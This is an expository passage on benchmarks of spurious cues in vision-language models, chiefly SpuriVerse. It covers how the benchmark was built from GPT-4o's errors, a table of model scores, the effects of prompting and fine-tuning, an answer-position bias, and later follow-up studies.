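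The claim that carefully selected training data help by up to 25 points rests on a comparison between models that also differed in design. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, had an average score of 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered web data. CommonPool-1B and DataComp-1B allow a closer comparison, because DataComp-1B is a filtered selection from the same source at the same scale. Filtering raised average ImageNet accuracy from 54.0% to 77.3%, but average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 62.0% with both datasets.

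### SpuriVerse: starting from a model's errors

Instead of choosing a cue and building a dataset around it, a benchmark designer can collect a model's mistakes and look for the cues that caused them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, did this with GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, and multiple-choice questions about photographs:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 questions from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong.
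2. They asked GPT-4o which errors a spurious cue could explain. It selected 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
3. For each accepted question, they generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in both sets.
4. They kept a question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models.

This left 124 questions, each with its original photograph and ten generated images containing the cue, for a total of 1,364 test items. About a third of the cues are objects that often occur together. In one such case, a person is walking with ski poles and the model answers that the person is skiing.

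The final filter is fairly loose. With ten images in each set, a 30-point drop means three more errors. Suppose a cue had no effect and three models each answered correctly half the time, independently from image to image. At least one model would then pass the filter by chance in about a third of such questions. The human review makes it less likely that many of the 124 cues have no effect, but individual cues may still have none.

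SpuriVerse also uses a broader idea of a spurious cue. Its most common category, 37% of the questions, covers errors in which the most prominent thing in the picture distracts the model. Another covers lookalikes, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether these cues predict the answers in any training data, and measuring this would be impractical for models trained on much of the web.

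They tested 15 models on the original photographs, on the generated images with the cue, and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
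| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Every model scored below chance on the original photographs. GPT-4o's low score is expected, because the set contains only questions it had already answered wrongly. Other models probably share some of its weaknesses, so the selection lowers their scores too. The generated images are a fairer test for GPT-4o, although it and two other models were also used to choose which questions to keep.

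Yang and colleagues warned three models in the prompt that the image might contain misleading features and asked them to describe these before answering. This raised accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o and by about 14 points for each of the other two, while accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than 2 points.

Fine-tuning on some of the generated images had a larger effect on cues the model had not seen in training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on the held-out photographs, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learn a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and that they normally get part of their accuracy from those shortcuts. The models may instead learn to avoid the most obvious answer, which would help on SpuriVerse and hurt elsewhere.

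*Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that option B is the correct answer to more than 60% of the SpuriVerse questions. A model that always chose B would therefore beat all 15 models in the original comparison. Fine-tuning could teach a model to favour B, which might explain part of the improvement and part of the loss on ordinary questions. It cannot easily explain all of the improvement, since 78.4% is well above what always choosing B would give.

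Ye and colleagues shuffled SpuriVerse's answer options before running their own tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.5%, and 47.4% when it reasoned step by step first. They then had a language model that could not see the image ask the vision model short factual questions, such as how many people were present, and work out the answer from the replies. After the language model was trained with reinforcement learning on 641 questions, this system scored 53.8%. On SeedBench, a set of everyday questions, it scored 76.4%, compared with 75.3% for the vision model alone, so it avoided the loss that Yang and colleagues saw after fine-tuning. Pairing the same trained language model with Gemma3-12B raised the score from 33.6% to 43.9% on SpuriVerse but lowered it from 67.9% to 64.4% on SeedBench.

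All these scores come from models released by mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Some newer evidence suggests that the underlying problem persists in smaller models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that large vision-language models often rely on correlations between objects and backgrounds, and that its method reduced the resulting errors in tests that included Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.
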